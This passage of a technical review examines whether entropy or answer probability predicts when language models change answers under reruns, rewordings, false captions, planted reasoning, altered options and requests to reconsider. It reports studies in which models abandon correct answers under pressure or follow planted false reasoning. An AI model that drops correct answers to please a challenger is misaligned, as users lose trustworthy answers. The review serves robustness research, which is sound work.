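Rounding can change the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a small Qwen model one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, a split closer than about 51/49. Rerunning the texts one at a time changed nothing. With a coarser number format, the logit shifts were eight times as large, but 99.9% of them were below 0.375, too small to overturn a split wider than about 59/41.

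This is the simplest case of the boundary argument. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical rounding shift was nearly the same size at every position they compared, so the margin alone determined which tokens were at risk. The shifts caused by rewording are larger and vary much more in size. For the untuned MedGemma, the average shift between two wordings of an X-ray question was roughly 20 times the typical rounding shift in the coarser format. A small margin is therefore a better guide to which answers will change on a rerun than under a rewording.

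In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in probabilities. Across four models and several kinds of processor, a token's probability varied noticeably from run to run if it was between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less if it was close to 0 or 1. They suggest that one could estimate this variation from the token probabilities of a single run.

The variation differs greatly between models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models pick the better reply in each pair ten times, at temperature 0 on one cloud platform. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's changes were concentrated on close calls. Its flip rate was about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight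 accounted for all its instability. Batching is the likely explanation, but Ayyagari did not isolate the causes.

### What a noise floor does to a flip rate

A flip rate of 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers change when the same prompt is rerun. If reruns change 1% of answers, the edit probably caused most of the flips, but if they change 7%, it may have caused none.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured a floor, which the 2024 toxicity study did not. Their floor is the share of disputes on which three runs of the same prompt did not all give the same verdict, and it ranged from 4% to 13%. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which they conclude is within the floor. But they count a flip when one new verdict differs from the most common of three, and this happens less often than disagreement among three runs. For a dispute with an 80/20 split between two verdicts, three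 runs disagree 48% of the time, but a fourth run differs from the majority of the first three only 26% of the time.

If only two verdicts compete, the chance flip rate is between one third and two thirds of the published floor, depending on how uneven the splits are. That gives the following comparison:

| Model | Flips under surface edits | Published floor | Estimated chance flips |
|---|---|---|---|
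| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |

On this estimate, surface edits flip more verdicts than chance would for every model except DeepSeek, whose flips could all be noise. GPT-4.1 and Claude exceed even the published floor, though this doesn't show in the average over the four models. So irrelevant details seem to change some verdicts, but only a few in a hundred.

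Other evidence makes an effect of this size plausible. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typing errors to text that models had to judge, and the verdicts flipped in 1.2% of cases for a Gemma model and 10.7% for a Llama model. Both models ran locally and always took the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain these flips.

A mismatch between the noise floor and the flip rate can also make prompt changes look too important. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calling a software tool with the right arguments. They ran each task ten times at temperature 0, and then with four harmless changes to the prompt, such as labels around the request. They report that the standard deviation from prompt changes was 11 to 58 times that from reruns.

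The two standard deviations appear to be on different scales. The one for reruns describes the total score over 150 tasks, and the one for prompt changes seems to describe single tasks. If it described total scores, a value of 16 percentage points could hardly occur in a model whose accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% under all four prompts. The published figures allow a conversion of both to the share of tasks whose result differs between two runs:

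| Model | Between identical runs | Between two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

On this scale, prompt changes matter a great deal for the small Llama model and somewhat for Gemini. For the larger Llama model, they change no more results than a rerun does.

A floor estimated from a few runs is rough. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) used a floor of 5.37% from two runs and warns that a different pair might have given a different value. That floor is an average across models, which ranged from no flips for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so one model's floor is a poor guide to another's.

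### Viewpoint and instructions

The viewpoint versions flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than chance could explain under any of these estimates. In 38% of disputes, verdicts survived the surface edits but flipped under a viewpoint version. GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts to 96% of the original posts, but still flipped on 17% of the viewpoint versions. Repeated runs on one telling of a story therefore can't reveal whether a model would judge another telling differently, even when its verdicts on the first are highly consistent.

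Whether viewpoint caused these flips is less clear. The original posts are in the first person, so the first-person version keeps the narrator's viewpoint and only removes the Reddit language. It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The appendix also shows that the instructions and labels differed between versions. The models had to decide whether the narrator of an original post was "the asshole", but whether someone in a rewritten post was "at fault" or "in the wrong". Only the six-point difference between the two rewritten versions suggests an effect of changing the narrator, and those versions also had different labels.

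Changes to the instructions alone certainly flip verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested three on unaltered posts:

| Change to the instructions | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Explain first, then give the verdict | 22.8% |
| Move the instructions to the system message, which a developer supplies separately from the user's text | 22.5% |
| Give no instructions and let the model reply freely | 55.0% |

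On the full sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, only 67.6% of verdicts matched across the structured formats. The appendix gives somewhat higher averages, from 71% to 78% for the four models.

The effect also varied by model. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's, although these percentages come from 100 posts per model and could be off by up to ten points. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models across repeated runs, yet its verdicts flipped most often when the instructions moved. Low entropy under one set of instructions therefore did not guarantee that a verdict would stay the same under another.

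The 55% for free replies is the least reliable of these figures. Without a list of verdicts to choose from, the models often gave advice and blamed no one, so another model had to assign each reply a verdict. On a validation sample, its verdicts matched one human rater's on 48% of replies and the other's on 56%. Many apparent flips may therefore be labeling errors. Agreement was much better when the researchers asked only whether a reply blamed the narrator.

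Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than any other factor, but the samples don't support a direct comparison. They chose the 1,200 posts so that GPT-4.1's first verdicts were split equally between four categories. In the full set, 56% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these are the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9% when the text is altered. Verdicts that blame no one are the least stable. The paper reports their flip rate as 54% in one place and 30% in another, both far above 8.9%. A sample with more of the less stable verdicts will show more flips regardless of which factor is changed.

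Across the instruction changes, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 went the other way. If the model's tendencies had stayed the same, random variation between runs would have produced roughly equal numbers. The flips after surface edits were nearly symmetrical. Entropy doesn't measure which way a verdict leans, so it can't distinguish the verdicts that a shift toward clearing the narrator overturns from those it strengthens.

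Reasoning before answering made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict across pairs of structured formats 77.6% of the time without extended thinking and 78.8% with it. The rate was 70.8% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.0% for R1, the version trained to reason. Rechecking in the written reasoning was a sign of uncertainty. When a model rechecked its reasoning under all three formats, its verdicts agreed on 38% of disputes, compared with 76% when it never rechecked. Over all disputes, the correlation between rechecking and agreement was −0.27, about as weak as the link between entropy and flips for GPT-4.1.

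### Flips that may be reasonable

In a personal dispute, the narrator's account is the only evidence, so rewriting it can change the evidence. By contrast, paraphrasing a question about an X-ray should not change the answer, because the answer depends on the image.

Some persuasion cues explicitly add new information about the dispute. If the narrator says that this isn't the first time he has reacted this way, the reader learns a fact about his behaviour and can sensibly blame him more. A report that most people think he overreacted is also evidence, though weaker. It increased the share of verdicts against him by 4.3 points, the largest shift of any cue. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that verdict changes from these cues may reflect the new information.

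The altered version of the tea dispute adds no new fact about the events, but it removes the narrator's question about whether he was wrong. A reader could reasonably infer that he is less willing to listen to his girlfriend. Another alteration of this kind replaced a narrator's statement of remorse for an outburst with a claim of innocence. Many people consider remorse when they make moral judgments, so a harsher verdict is easy to defend.

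The viewpoint versions are harder to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva grant that a retelling can change how much control a person seems to have had, how clear that person's intentions are and how close the people seem. Calling the narrator "the main person" makes the account sound like an impartial report, while a reader of the original might allow for a self-serving narrator. A person can also be at fault without being an asshole, so changing the label changes the question, and a different verdict may be correct.

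Some surface edits may remove relevant details. In a post about body image, one edit deleted the sentence that gave the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict. But one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 of the posts and the other in 8, and they agreed about which posts had them no more often than they would have by chance.

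A flip is most clearly unjustified when the only change is moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, because the story is exactly the same. A flip is more debatable when the prompt asks for an explanation first. The facts don't change, but a model that writes out both sides before choosing may notice something it would otherwise have missed, so the flip could be an improvement.

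## Misleading captions, changed answer options and requests to reconsider

When a paraphrase flips an answer, the model has contradicted itself, because neither the evidence nor the correct answer has changed. By contrast, a false caption adds evidence, removing an option can change which answer is correct, and "Are you sure?" suggests that the first answer was wrong. A flip after one of these changes may only mean that the model took account of something new, as it sometimes should. *Certainty robustness* (2026), a benchmark that challenges models with "Are you sure?", uses the standard that a model should change its answer only if the first one was wrong.

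These changes also push answers in a particular direction. A false hint usually moves the margin away from the right answer, whereas a paraphrase may move it either way. If a hint lowers the log-odds margin of right answers by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a 60/40 answer flips almost every time, a 90/10 answer 79% of the time and a 99/1 answer about 6% of the time, so entropy predicts the flips well. If the hint lowers the margin by 8, all three flip almost every time despite their different entropies. A hint that supports a wrong answer the model already gives makes that answer less likely to flip, however uncertain it was.

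### False captions and planted reasoning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. All five started as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which their developers then trained with reinforcement learning (RL), a method that rewards a model for good answers. The models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The questions were about simple visual facts, such as how many chairs are in a picture or whether a lamp is above a table.

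The researchers changed the prompts in three ways. First, they added a false caption to the question ("This is an image where the lamp is not above the table"). Second, they began the model's reasoning with a similar false statement and let the model continue. Third, they suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty, finished thought, which adds no false evidence.

They took two measurements under the default prompt: the output entropy over the answer letters, and the probability of the correct letter. They then computed how well each measurement separated the questions a model got right after the change from those it got wrong. These are the AUROCs, with low entropy counting as a prediction of a right answer:

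| Model | No reasoning: entropy | No reasoning: correct letter | False reasoning: entropy | False reasoning: correct letter | False caption: entropy | False caption: correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 0.732 | 0.958 | 0.778 | 0.945 | 0.638 | 0.722 |
| Video-R1 | 0.740 | 0.881 | 0.814 | 0.883 | 0.710 | 0.732 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 0.727 | 0.899 | 0.751 | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.670 |
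| VLAA-Thinker | 0.653 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.611 | 0.594 | 0.635 |
| Vision-R1 | 0.565 | 0.818 | 0.657 | 0.637 | 0.487 | 0.653 |

The probability of the correct letter did better than entropy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Entropy did worst with false captions, where its AUROC ranged from 0.487 to 0.710, compared with about 0.82 for plain paraphrases of chest X-ray questions.

Certainty protected Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker the least. False reasoning reduced the probability they gave to the correct letter almost to zero but changed their entropy only moderately. They were therefore confident in the wrong answer, and measuring entropy after the change would have given a user little warning. Adding "But I think" after the false statement restored much of the lost probability, so the models still had the information from the image.

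Zhao and colleagues suggest that Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker follow the planted reasoning to its wrong conclusion, whereas SpaceR tends to ignore it. The drawback of ignoring it is that many right answers contradicted the written reasoning before them, most often in the models that best resisted the changes.

Vision-R1's entropy may also be a poor predictor because it is close to zero for nearly every answer once the model has reasoned. On each of four datasets, the average entropy of the final answer was below 0.0004 with reasoning and between 0.01 and 0.10 without. Entropy measured after the reasoning shows how firmly the answer follows from what the model has just written, but not whether the model would reason the same way again.

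SpaceR's entropy, by contrast, is oddly high. Over the whole vocabulary, it averaged about 10.8, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over at least 1,700 tokens. That is hard to reconcile with its 78% accuracy on one of the benchmarks. The AUROCs use a different entropy, restricted to the answer letters, but the anomaly is still a reason for caution about SpaceR, which had the most striking result.

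The false captions seem to have misled the models more than they made them unsure. When the researchers added "I'm not sure" as an option, the models chose it for between 0.3% and 10% of the questions with false captions, and Vision-R1 chose it least. True captions raised accuracy, so trusting a caption isn't a mistake in itself. Commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted false captions better, though some of their errors came from reinterpreting the image to fit the caption. For example, one model took a cooler to be a "bucket".

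### Staying correct and staying the same

The stronger predictor in the table requires the correct answer, so no user can calculate it. It also has an advantage over entropy that is unrelated to flips, because Zhao and colleagues predict whether an answer is correct after the change, not whether it stayed the same. An unchanged wrong answer therefore counts as a failure.

This matters only if Zhao and colleagues included questions that the models got wrong from the start. They don't say whether they did, but the size of the gaps suggests it. When a model gets a question right, the probability of the correct letter is the probability of the model's own answer. That probability ranks yes/no questions exactly as entropy does, and four-option questions similarly. A gap as large as 0.958 against 0.732 would therefore be very unlikely if the test had covered only answers that were right at first.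 Their explanation for the gap, that entropy can be low when a model is confidently wrong, also suggests that they included questions the models initially got wrong.

An invented example shows how much the wrong answers could matter. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under the default prompt. After the change, four of the right answers become wrong and two of the wrong answers become right.

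A score that records only whether the first answer was right has an AUROC of 0.90 on this test. If entropy predicted the flips perfectly, the six answers that change would all have higher entropy than the 94 that don't. Its AUROC would still be only 0.58 if the stable wrong answers were as confident as the stable right ones. Entropy loses points for the 18 wrong answers that were confident and didn't change, although low entropy should identify these answers as stable.

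SpaceR's 0.958 may therefore mostly reflect that it gets the same questions right with and without reasoning. Suppressing its reasoning changed its accuracy by 1.4 points or less on four of the five benchmarks. Entropy's AUROC for predicting the flips themselves could be higher or lower than the 0.732 in the table.

The researchers chose the claim in each false caption at random from the wrong options. A yes/no question has only one wrong option, so if the model's original answer was wrong, the caption always supports it. That answer will probably stay the same even if it was close to 50/50.

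### Adding or removing an answer option

Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, avoided part of this problem by testing whether uncertainty predicts flips among answers that were right at first. They tested 12 models on visual question answering (VQA), using 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, including MRI scans, X-rays and photographs of skin.

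They altered the options in two ways. In the milder version, they added "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer. In the harsher version, they replaced the right answer with this option, which then became correct.

In the harsher version, every initially correct answer has to change, because the option the model chose has been removed. The model passes if it switches to "none" and fails if it picks one of the remaining wrong options. The test therefore measures whether uncertainty predicts a change to a wrong answer.

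Fazla and colleagues compared eight measures of uncertainty. The most reliable was usually the probability of the option that the model chose, which is available without the answer key. They also calculated repeat-sampling entropy from ten replies at a temperature of 0.6. These are the AUROCs for seven of the models:

| Model | "None" added: probability | "None" added: entropy | Right answer replaced: probability | Right answer replaced: entropy |
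|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-72B | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.770 | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.814 | 0.582 | 0.668 | 0.527 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.798 | 0.773 | 0.648 | 0.591 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.773 | 0.667 | 0.626 | 0.562 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.685 | 0.791 | 0.656 | 0.615 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.672 | 0.731 | 0.670 | 0.525 |

Across all 12 models, the median AUROC of the chosen option's probability was 0.81 when "none" was an extra option and 0.67 when it replaced the right answer. The 0.81 is close to the results for paraphrases and reordered options, which makes sense because adding a wrong option is a small change that lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.8 points. The weakest measures for GPT-4.1 Mini were based on how widely the ten replies were scattered after being converted into vectors. When "none" replaced the right answer, their AUROCs were about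 0.53, little better than guessing.

The link also seems to hold for answers that were wrong at first. Those that became right had higher average uncertainty than those that stayed wrong, although few became right in the harsher version.

It is less clear how useful a warning based on these measures would be, because the share of right answers that flipped is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B with "none" added, one table lists 82 flips among 598 right answers (14%), while the baseline in another implies 25%. If the true share is lower, more of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

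The title is pessimistic because a safety net should work on the question the model is given. When the researchers replaced the right answer, accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, but uncertainty rose far too little to reflect the drop and sometimes fell. MedGemma-4B's accuracy dropped from 37% to about 6%, while its confidence stayed about the same. The AUROCs in the table come from uncertainty on the original question, with the right answer among the options, which a clinician who sees only the defective question can't measure.

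Uncertainty was also least useful on the types of images where the models were least accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of MRI questions correctly, and its uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones best there. On tissue slides and endoscopy images, it was right about a third of the time, and no uncertainty measure detected errors with an AUROC much above 0.60. Fazla and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is informative about which answers are fragile, but not yet strongly or consistently enough to predict individual flips.

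### Asking a model to think again

A user can also question an answer without changing the options. In an early test, Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 yes/no questions about causes and questions about whether an argument is valid. After each answer, they replied "Please think again carefully". They ran the models at temperature 0, where about 1% of answers differed between identical runs.

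| Task and model | Accuracy before and after | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes, GPT-4o | 67% → 66% | 13% | 23% |
| Causes, GPT-4 Turbo | 70% → 60% | 51% | 86% |
| Causes, Mistral | 68% → 45% | 80% | 100% |
| Arguments, GPT-4o | 62% → 66% | 12% | 30% |
| Arguments, GPT-4 Turbo | 66% → 45% | 83% | 98% |
| Arguments, Mistral | 68% → 33% | 98% | 99% |

All three models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but Mistral reversed nearly every answer about arguments. So if a user had asked it to reconsider only its wrong answers, it would have seemed excellent at correcting itself.

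Pawitan and Holmes compared these changes with the probability that the two OpenAI models had given to the answer word. The models changed their answers less often when this probability was higher, but they still changed them easily when it was about 0.9.

That figure is less surprising than it looks, because a probability of 0.9 was low for these models. The median was above 0.995 in every case except GPT-4o on arguments, where it was 0.93. The overall rates are stronger evidence. GPT-4 Turbo changed 88% of its answers about arguments, and half of its answers there had a probability above 0.995. Even if every answer it kept was in that half, it changed 76% of that half. An answer with a probability of 0.995 has an entropy of less than 0.05 bits, so it would have counted as safe under almost any entropy threshold.

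How often the models changed their answers depended heavily on the wording of the request. In a second version, the researchers first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. On the questions about causes, Mistral changed 2% of its answers, down from 87% in the first version, and GPT-4 Turbo changed 35%, down from 61%. The original question was the same in both versions, so entropy measured on it can't predict both rates.

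### Initial confidence and changes of mind

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether initial confidence predicts a change of mind. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded the probability of its answer. In a second prompt, they gave Gemma the answer and accuracy of a fictional other model, both of which they had chosen. In some runs they also hid Gemma's first answer from it.

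In one condition Gemma saw neither its own answer nor any advice. Any changes came from random sampling and the altered wording, so this condition is the closest to a paraphrase test. The share of answers that changed fell roughly linearly as initial confidence rose ($R^2 = 0.93$). But the $R^2$ value appears to be based on averages over groups of questions with similar confidence, so it doesn't show how predictable individual changes are.

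Opposing advice produced a much sharper pattern. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it nearly always switched below a certain confidence level and mostly kept its answer above it. Advice that shifted the model toward the other answer by a similar amount on every question would produce this pattern.

One can compare these thresholds with what a rational model would do. If Gemma's answer is right with probability $c$ and an independent adviser with accuracy $a$ chooses the other option, the odds that Gemma is right become

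$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-a}{a},$$

so it should switch only if $c$ is below $a$. Gemma switched far more readily:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching is rational | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | The same threshold before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.9997 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.99997 |

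An adviser that is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin flip, yet it overturned most answers with confidence below 0.77. Kumaran and colleagues divided the logits by 3.3 to make the confidence scores match Gemma's accuracy. The last column reverses this to show the probabilities a user would read directly from the model. At a probability of 0.99 on this unadjusted scale, the model would usually keep its answer against the 50% adviser but change it for the 60% one. Confidence therefore predicts these changes well, but the level needed for an answer to survive depends on the challenge. The high probabilities needed to resist the advice also fit the finding that GPT-4 Turbo abandoned most of its answers above 0.995.

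Showing Gemma its earlier answer made it much less likely to change that answer. Opposing advice changed 85% of answers when the first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. An ordinary conversation keeps the earlier answer visible, so a model may keep an answer there that it would have changed in a fresh session.

Later reasoning models vary widely in how well they resist pressure. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine of them eight times in a row on every question they had first answered correctly. Claude 4.5 switched to a wrong answer at least once on 52% of these questions, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for GPT-OSS-120B, although the models often returned to the right answer later. Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most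 effective challenge for every model. Claims that most people disagreed worked especially well on Claude, while the GPT models were more sensitive to emotional appeals and rudeness.

For these reasoning models, confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57. That figure is for errors rather than flips, but Li and colleagues also tried to use confidence to prevent flips. They gave the models their own confidence scores during the conversation, a method that had helped ordinary language models. It failed with the reasoning models, and random scores worked better than the real ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence that builds up as a model writes a long chain of reasoning.

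## Wordings that each get a confident but different answer

Even a paraphrase, which adds no evidence or pressure, can move a model from one confident answer to the opposite one. If a model gives yes a probability of 95% under one wording and 5% under another, its answer flips, but its output entropy is only 0.29 bits both times. Running the model with only one wording would miss this, because most of the uncertainty lies between the wordings. A standard identity from information theory separates the uncertainty between wordings from the uncertainty within each one.

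### Splitting the entropy

Suppose a user picks one of $Q$ wordings at random. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under wording $i$, and let $\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_i p_i(y)$ be the average over wordings. Writing out the average inside the entropy formula gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log_2 \bar p(y) = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_i\sum_y p_i(y)\log_2 \bar p(y).$$

The logarithm of $\bar p(y)$ equals $\log_2 p_i(y)$ minus $\log_2 \frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}$, so the sum splits in two:

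$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_i\sum_y p_i(y)\log_2\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}}_{\text{between wordings}}.$$

The within part is the average output entropy. The between part is the mutual information between the answer and the wording, which is the average number of bits one learns about the answer from knowing which wording the model received. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every wording produces the same probabilities.

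Here is the split for some yes/no questions under two wordings each:

| Yes/no under each wording | Total (bits) | Within | Between | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 and 5/95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | yes |
| 52/48 and 48/52 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 | yes |
| 99.98/0.02 and 35/65 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.44 | yes |
| 99/1 and 60/40 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.21 | no |

The top two rows have the same total entropy of one bit, and both answers flip. For the near-tie at 52/48, almost all of that entropy lies within wordings, so output entropy is high under either wording and indicates that the answer could flip. For the 95/5 answer, 0.71 bits lie between wordings, so output entropy is low under either wording and doesn't indicate the flip. The third row is the untuned MedGemma's answer about pleural effusion.

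The between part doesn't measure flipping either, because it depends on how far the probabilities move, while a flip depends on whether they cross 50%. It is 0.21 bits for the stable answer in the last row and almost zero for the near-tie, which flips.

The two parts of a yes/no answer's entropy can't add up to more than 1 bit. If the within part is 0.99 bits, the between part is at most 0.01. But if the within part is 0.29, the between part can be anything from 0 to 0.71, so an answer with low entropy under each wording may be completely stable or may flip as in the top row.

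### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica and colleagues measure sensitivity as normalised entropy across prompts, which gives the total but not the split. Their total also means something different, because they ran their models at temperature 0 and their published values match a tally of one label per rewording. For example, a question that gets the right label under 29 of 30 rewordings has a sensitivity of 0.08, which is the normalised entropy of a 29–1 tally over seven possible labels (six classes and one for invalid replies).

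Because a tally counts only one answer per wording, all the entropy in it comes from differences between wordings. The 95/5 and 52/48 cases then look identical, since each has one yes and one no. Sensitivity therefore measures whether the answer flips, not whether the model was confident each time.

Errica and colleagues pair sensitivity with a second measure, consistency, which asks whether rewordings lead to the same mistakes on different items of one class. For two items $x$ and $x'$ with the same correct label, it is

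$$C(x, x') = 1 - \frac12\sum_y \left|\bar p(y \mid x) - \bar p(y \mid x')\right|.$$

Suppose two questions should both be labelled "Number", but the model labels each one "Description" under 10 of 30 rewordings. Their consistency is 1. If the model instead labels the second question "Entity" in those ten cases, the consistency drops to 0.67. The measure compares only how many times each label appears, so the first pair would still score 1 if a different ten rewordings misled the model on each question.

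The results for two tasks show why one might want both measures. TREC asks for the type of answer that a question calls for, such as a person or a number, and Web of Science asks for the research field of a text. With the simplest prompt, the averages were:

| Task | Model | Sensitivity | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Llama 3 70B | 0.13 | 0.69 | 85% |
| TREC | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 | 0.66 | 74% |
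| Web of Science | Llama 3 70B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Web of Science | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.11 | 0.48 | 61% |

Llama 3 rarely changed its answers on Web of Science, but it was wrong more than a third of the time. Its low consistency there probably reflects ordinary errors, so rewording the prompt would do little for this task. If the model gave every text a fixed label and 63% of the labels in each field were right, consistency would be between about 0.42 and 0.53, depending on how the errors were spread over the other fields.

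On TREC, rewording the prompt did help. Llama 3's ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?", and the prompt didn't say which class dates belong to. Errica and colleagues added a sentence assigning them to "Number". Correct labels for the ten questions rose from 152 to 259 of 300. They tested the fix on the same questions that had suggested it and didn't try an irrelevant sentence for comparison, but the gain is large. These flips seem to have occurred because the instructions didn't cover dates, so the model classified them differently under different rewordings.

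Consistency also helped identify questions that the model got wrong almost every time. Llama 3 never labelled "What color is indigo?" correctly in 30 rewordings, but did so in all 30 once the prompt assigned colours to "Entity". Sensitivity would have been zero if the wrong label was always the same.

### The split for free-text answers

Entropy needs a fixed list of answers. When a model replies in its own words, "USA" and "The United States" count as different outcomes unless someone groups them, and grouping loses the difference between a near miss and an unrelated answer. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, therefore replaced entropy with variance. They represent each answer as a vector, so that similar answers lie close together, and measure how widely the vectors scatter. This scatter splits in the same way as entropy:

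$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}},$$

where $U_{\text{within}}$ is the average scatter of the answers to one wording and $U_{\text{between}}$ is the scatter of the wordings' average answers. Applied to a yes/no question with answers coded as 1 and 0, the method puts 81% of the variance between wordings for the 95/5 and 5/95 pair, and 0.2% for the near-tie. The entropy split gives 71% and 0.1%, so the two methods agree closely on these cases.

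Cox and colleagues used 1,000 factual questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ). They collected 12 replies per question and varied the number of paraphrases, from one with 12 replies to six with two replies each. They tested GPT-3.5, the base version of Llama 2 7B (trained only to continue text) and its chat version (trained further on human feedback).

They then calculated the share of each model's uncertainty that lay between wordings. Some of this share is due to chance. The average of $n$ random replies has $1/n$ of the variance of a single reply, so the averages for different wordings would differ even if wording had no effect. Cox and colleagues use $1/n$ as the baseline for this reason:

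| Wordings × replies | Baseline | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | NQ, base | NQ, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model depends more on wording than the base model, and that training on human feedback may be the cause. The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size is doubtful because of how the formula handles questions with no uncertainty. To avoid dividing zero by zero, they add a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator. A question that gets 12 identical answers therefore scores 50%, although its wording made no difference.

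If the table averages this score over questions, such cases would raise every row except the last. Suppose 40% of questions get identical answers and wording has no effect on the rest. The 2 × 6 average would then be about 30% instead of 16.7%. A chat model that gives identical answers more often than a base model would also score higher without being more sensitive to wording. The 6 × 2 row doesn't have this problem because its baseline is 50%. Its measured shares are only 3 to 5 points above that baseline, and the chat model's share is about one point higher than the base model's.

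With two replies per wording, chance would hide about half of any true effect, so an excess of 3 to 5 points suggests that wording accounts for roughly 6% to 9% of the uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty in these models' free-text answers would then show up as differences between replies to the same wording, which repeated sampling can detect. But the average could still include a minority of questions like the 95/5 pair.

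The calibration gain that Cox and colleagues report is better evidence that wording matters. They use "calibration" to mean the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by the uncertainty score. For the chat model, spreading the 12 replies over six paraphrases instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on NQ. For the base model, it rose by less than 0.01 on both. If all paraphrases produced the same distribution of answers, spreading the replies would have made no difference.

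For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six replies to six paraphrases gave an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.835 for 12 replies to one paraphrase, so varying the wording helped more than doubling the number of replies. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, whereas varying the temperature improved the AUROC but reduced accuracy somewhat. Paraphrasing helped ordinary entropy less. Its AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.801 on TriviaQA with four paraphrases and stayed near 0.54 on NQ. All of these AUROCs measure how well the scores predict errors, so they don't show how well any of them would predict flips.

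### Confidence scores that change with the instructions

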